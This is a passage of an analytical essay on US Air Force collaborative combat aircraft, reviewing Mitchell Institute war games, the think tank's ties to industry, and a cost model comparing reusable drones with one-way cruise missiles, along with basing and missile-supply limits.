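Advocates of both multirole and specialised aircraft claim that their approach confuses the enemy. If every aircraft can both search and shoot, the enemy gains nothing by trying to tell them apart. Gunzinger and colleagues argue that specialists also confuse the enemy, who cannot reliably tell how each CCA is equipped and has to treat them all as threats. This works best if the specialists share an airframe, and it stops working once one of them switches on its radar. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four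 Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends using AI to exploit both numbers and deception. Aircraft with a common airframe and varied equipment could do this.

Modular aircraft are the obvious compromise, at least for missions that need similar speed and range. Players in the 2023 game suggested common standards and highly adaptable aircraft. They also saw benefits in several types, including more competition between manufacturers and more ways to take off and land.

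### The 2023 war game

The most detailed public games come from the Mitchell Institute, which belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, an advocacy group for the US Air Force. Its February 2024 report describes a July 2023 game set during a Chinese attack on Taiwan in 2030. Air Force and industry operators, engineers and technologists formed three American teams, and another team played China.

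One American team had to clear Chinese fighters and radar aircraft out of the way of a strike, another had to protect American radar aircraft and tankers, and the third had to attack the air defences of Chinese warships. They could use existing aircraft and ten invented CCA designs from a game the year before. The table shows how many CCAs the teams requested for the first two days.

| Design | Main features | Number requested |
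|---|---|---|
| CCA-5 | One-way aircraft with two air-to-air missiles | 402 |
| CCA-10 | Unarmed jammer | 88 |
| CCA-9 | Unarmed scout and radio relay | 30 |
| CCA-3 | Reusable, with six air-to-air missiles | 18 |
| CCA-4 | Reusable, for attacking air defences | 18 |
| CCA-6 | Carries two anti-ship missiles | 6 |
| CCA-1 and CCA-2 | Supersonic, with air-to-air and ground-attack missiles | 0 |
| CCA-7 and CCA-8 | Loitering strike weapons | 0 |

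About 72 per cent of the requests were for the CCA-5, which is roughly the size of a long-range cruise missile and cost between $2 million and $15 million in the game. The teams expected heavy losses against intact air defences and would rather lose uncrewed aircraft than crewed ones.

The team clearing the way for the strike planned to send 110 CCA-5s and 30 jammers ahead of its fighters. Some would listen for enemy radars, some would fly in groups of four to look like crewed fighters, and others would wait for Chinese radar aircraft. This would force the Chinese defenders to reveal their positions and use up missiles. A second wave would then pair each crewed fighter with two CCA-3s. For the following two weeks, the teams moved towards reusable aircraft that carried more weapons.

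No team requested the supersonic designs, which cost more than $40 million each. The players reasoned that at that price the Air Force should buy more F-35s instead. They agreed that CCAs should supplement crewed fighters, not replace them.

Defense One's *Robot wingmen vs. China* (2024) interpreted the game as suggesting that cheaper is better. That fits the first two days, but fits the later shift to mid-priced aircraft less well. The game was also a poor test of specialised against multi-role aircraft, because the teams had no cheap multi-role aircraft to choose. The supersonic designs came closest to being multi-role, but they were the most expensive.

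The 402 requests show what the players thought would work, but not how many Chinese aircraft a CCA-5 would shoot down or whether Chinese crews would waste missiles on it. To measure the CCA-5's effect, researchers would need to play the same battle many times with and without it, using loss rates from tests.

The players' preferences also changed. In a 2024 exercise, the team assigned the same job of clearing the way did use the supersonic CCA-1, to screen older F-15EX fighters.

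### Later games and the institute's ties

*Logistics While Under Attack* (Gunzinger, 2025) reports on that exercise, which was held to find out what it would take to keep CCAs flying for a week. More than 60 people from several Air Force commands, the Air Force's research laboratory and industry took part (Mitchell Institute, 2024). Three teams first made plans without considering supplies, and logistics specialists then worked out what the plans required.

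The teams asked for 45 per cent more one-way CCAs than the institute had assumed were in stock. Their original plans could also have used up all the Air Force's air-to-air missiles in the region in less than a week. Two of the three teams responded by sending more aircraft to jam or act as decoys and fewer to fire missiles. One team invented a loitering weapon and asked for 2,000 of them at about $50,000 each. The $100 million total would buy five CCAs at the Air Force's target price.

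The missile shortage is a more reliable finding than the teams' tactics because it comes from comparing planned use with an estimated stock. It is also a good argument for specialised aircraft, since an air force without enough missiles gains more from another jammer than from another aircraft with empty missile racks.

The institute's June 2025 game compared two possible American air forces in 2035. Both included CCAs, but one also had 40 new F-47 fighters and about three times as many B-21 stealth bombers. British, Australian and Japanese officers joined the American players. Neither force could attack continuously, so both teams planned bursts of strikes with gaps that China could use to recover. Gunzinger and Penney (2026), who report these results in *Rebuilding America's Air Force*, suggest using CCAs to keep pressure on China during those gaps.

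The players unanimously preferred the more modern force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*. This is unsurprising, since that force had better aircraft and assumed a larger budget. Both forces had CCAs, so the comparison also cannot show how much difference CCAs made.

Retired Air Force officers wrote or co-wrote all three reports, and people from defence companies played in the games. Executives from General Atomics and Kratos, which makes the Valkyrie, spoke at the launch of the 2024 report, according to the Mitchell Institute's event notice (2024). The General Atomics speaker was Curtis Wilson, and a man of the same name led a team in the 2024 exercise.

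These people know the subject, but the Air Force and its suppliers would benefit if Congress funded more aircraft. All three reports recommend buying CCAs and more crewed combat aircraft. The missile shortage also supports a request for more money, though anyone with access to the stock figures could check whether missiles are short.

CSBA also receives money from companies and government agencies, but Sharp is more critical of the Air Force. Sharp models 500 CCAs at 25 sites in Japan and the Philippines to estimate how many sorties they could fly in a day. Aircraft that return quickly fly more often but use more fuel, missiles and maintenance, while those that stay near Taiwan fly less often and need better equipment to survive. No single way of using and basing the fleet was best. The model leaves out combat between the two sides and teamwork with crewed aircraft, and Sharp warns leaders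 not to base decisions on it alone.

Sharp wants the Air Force to stop presenting CCAs as useful for almost everything and choose what they are for. *To Counter China, America's Next CCA Needs a Different Mission* (Malandrino, 2026), by a CSBA colleague of Sharp's, proposes that the second batch protect tankers and radar aircraft. One of the Mitchell teams had the same job in 2023, so there is already a rough plan to test.

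The case for flexibility is stronger if planners do not know which war they will fight. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a June 2026 game in which players tested a possible 2036 force against several crises at once, including a Russian attack on NATO. A fleet designed only for the waters around Taiwan might be poorly suited to that combination of crises.

### When a reusable aircraft is cheaper

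A reusable aircraft costs more than a one-way weapon, but an air force can spread its price over many flights. Let P be its price, C the cost of each sortie and q the chance of losing it on any one sortie. If q stays constant, the aircraft flies an average of 1/q sorties, including its last, so:

cost per sortie = P ÷ (1/q) + C = P × q + C

A one-way drone or cruise missile costs its full price, E, every time. The two options cost the same when:

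q = (E − C) ÷ P

For example, suppose an aircraft costs $20 million, the Air Force's target price for a CCA, and each sortie costs another $200,000, including $100,000 for one small bomb. The alternative is a $1 million cruise missile, and each sortie or missile is assumed to hit one target every time.

| Chance of loss per sortie | Average sorties flown | Reusable aircraft, cost per target | Cruise missile, cost per target |
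|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $0.4 million | $1 million |
| 2% | 50 | $0.6 million | $1 million |
| 4% | 25 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 10% | 10 | $2.2 million | $1 million |
| 20% | 5 | $4.2 million | $1 million |

A $20 million reusable aircraft carrying one bomb is cheaper than the cruise missile if its loss rate is below 4 per cent. That threshold falls to 2.7 per cent if the aircraft costs $30 million, and rises to 8.5 per cent if the $20 million aircraft carries two bombs and hits two targets. If the enemy shoots down a quarter of the cruise missiles, each missile hit costs $1.33 million and the threshold for the $20 million aircraft with one bomb is 5.7 per cent. The reusable aircraft is never cheaper in this example than a one-way drone that costs $200,000 or less.

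A short war also favours one-way weapons, because a reusable aircraft may not fly often enough to justify its price. At a 1 per cent loss rate, an aircraft in a war that allows only ten sorties would fly 9.6 on average, at about $2.3 million per sortie. The war would have to allow about 29 sorties for the aircraft to be cheaper than the cruise missile. This assumes that a surviving aircraft is worth nothing after the war, which understates its value if there is a later one.

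*Expendable missiles vs. reusable platform costs and historical data* (Hamilton, 2012), a RAND study of the same question, examined American air attacks on ground targets since the Vietnam War. It found that relying only on one-way weapons made financial sense only if all the wars fought during the weapons' lifetime lasted less than about ten days in total. Today's cheapest drones cost far less than the cruise missiles of that time, so ten days is probably too low for some missions. The study still shows why an air force that buys only missiles risks higher costs if its wars are long.

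Reuse can make sense even for small drones. Hamilton (2021), in *Comparing the Cost-Effectiveness of Expendable Versus Reusable Small Air Vehicles*, found that reusable decoys and jammers were often relatively inexpensive in defended airspace.

The same formula helps to explain the war-game choices. In the 2024 exercise, the one-way CCA-5 cost $2 million to $6 million and the reusable CCA-3 cost $30 million to $40 million. At the midpoint of each range, and assuming a CCA-3 sortie costs $100,000 excluding missiles, the CCA-3 is the cheaper way to give the enemy one more target only if its loss rate is below about 11 per cent. It is the cheaper way to bring missiles to the battle at any loss rate below about 34 per cent, because it carries six missiles and the CCA-5 carries two.

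This fits the players' plan to start with one-way aircraft and shift towards reusable ones later, when they expected defences to be weaker. It also suggests that decoys should remain cheap one-way aircraft for longer than missile carriers should. But no one, including the players, knows the real loss rates.

Cruise missiles are therefore a strong alternative to CCAs for attacking fixed targets in a short war or through dense defences. The case for them is weaker for patrols and escorts, because a one-way aircraft is lost even if it finds no target, while a reusable one can return with its missiles.

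The formula leaves out costs that do not depend on the number of sorties, such as research, software and permanent staff. Sharp (2025), in *CCA Sticker Shock*, estimates that a fleet of CCAs would cost $35 billion to $55 billion in total through 2045 if each aircraft cost $9 million, and $80 billion to $125 billion if each cost $37 million. Roughly quadrupling the price of each aircraft would thus slightly more than double the total cost. Buying cheaper specialists would therefore save less than their prices suggest, especially if each type needed its own support. Sharp's figures rely partly on a survey of experts' expectations, because the Air Force has little experience of running such a fleet.

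### Whether CCAs are too expensive to lose

Sharp (2025) reports in *Ready Player None?* that Air Force officials have said CCAs are not "attritable". Sharp compares them to a sturdy tumbler, somewhere between a disposable cup and crystal glassware. Critics can reasonably ask whether commanders would risk a $20 million jet as freely as the war-game players risked the CCA-5.

The reply is that a commander should compare the loss of a CCA with what it prevents. The Congressional Research Service reports the older, more cautious official estimate that a CCA costs about a third as much as a crewed fighter. At that price, the Air Force would break even on aircraft costs if losing three CCAs saved one fighter, and it might also save a pilot. Whether those losses would save a fighter depends on how often the enemy shoots at CCAs instead of fighters, which the war games assumed rather than measured.

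The supply of CCAs may be a bigger problem than their price. If 100 CCAs each flew one sortie a day and the enemy shot down 10 per cent of those flying each day, about 48 would be left after a week. At Anduril's planned rate of 150 a year, replacing the other 52 would take about four months. A commander might therefore hold back aircraft that are cheap enough to lose, because replacements would not arrive in time.

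### Whether they would survive long enough

In *September 2025 Letter*, aerospace analyst Richard Aboulafia writes that better software "won’t compensate for any hardware inadequacies". A slow or easily detected escort could be shot down before it does anything useful.

Supporters reply that a CCA does not have to survive the whole battle. A decoy succeeds if the enemy wastes a missile on it. A missile carrier needs to survive until it can fire, which is harder. Gunzinger and colleagues note that China's longest-range air-to-air missiles outrange the AIM-120, which American CCAs have fired in tests. A CCA might therefore have to fly well inside the enemy's range before it could shoot.

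The objection is much stronger against missile carriers than against decoys. Stealth would help a missile carrier get close enough, but it would also raise the price, and the loss rate would have to fall enough to justify that. In the cruise missile example, adding $10 million to the aircraft's price is worthwhile only if it cuts the loss rate from 6 per cent to below 4 per cent.

### Bases, maintenance and supplies

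Attacks on air bases were the greatest risk to American aircraft in the June 2025 game. Both teams moved many of their forces further back, where fewer Chinese missiles could reach them, but the longer flights meant fewer sorties. The Chinese team also used small drones hidden in Alaska to attack tankers on the ground.

The first CCAs cannot refuel in flight, and Sharp assumed they could fly 750 nautical miles out and still return. That is half the distance from Guam to Taiwan, so they would probably have to fly from Japan or the Philippines, well within reach of Chinese missiles.

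The war-game players planned for this by spreading CCAs across many small sites. They particularly liked designs that could launch from a road or by rocket, because China would find it harder to stop them by bombing runways. The CCAs now in production use runways, so results that depended on rocket-launched aircraft are weak evidence for buying the Fury or the Vengeance. Those results may support a different design for the second batch.

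Small sites are also harder to supply. The 2024 teams considered it very risky to send crewed C-130 transports to islands close to the fighting, so they stored replacement CCAs there before the war. They expected local businesses to provide much of the fuel, food and water, which would require agreements with other governments. They also worried that the Air Force's weapons-loading equipment was too large for small teams at remote sites.

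The teams thought the Air Force had enough ground staff, but only if CCAs need much less maintenance than crewed aircraft. That is plausible, because CCAs have no cockpit and would fly less in peacetime. However, faults in a stored aircraft may go unnoticed until a war starts. Aboulafia quotes a colleague, Jeremiah Gertler, who warns that planned spending on new aircraft is growing much faster than spending on upkeep.

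The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military's Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040* projects that American fighters will be available less often between 2026 and 2040, even though the fleet will be younger on average, because stealthy aircraft are difficult to maintain. A stealthy CCA that flies repeatedly might also be hard to maintain, though simple decoys could avoid much of this work.

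Even with plenty of well-maintained aircraft in the region, the Air Force could be unable to arm them all for long. If the 500 CCAs in Sharp's model each flew one sortie a day and fired two missiles each time, they would use 7,000 missiles in a week.
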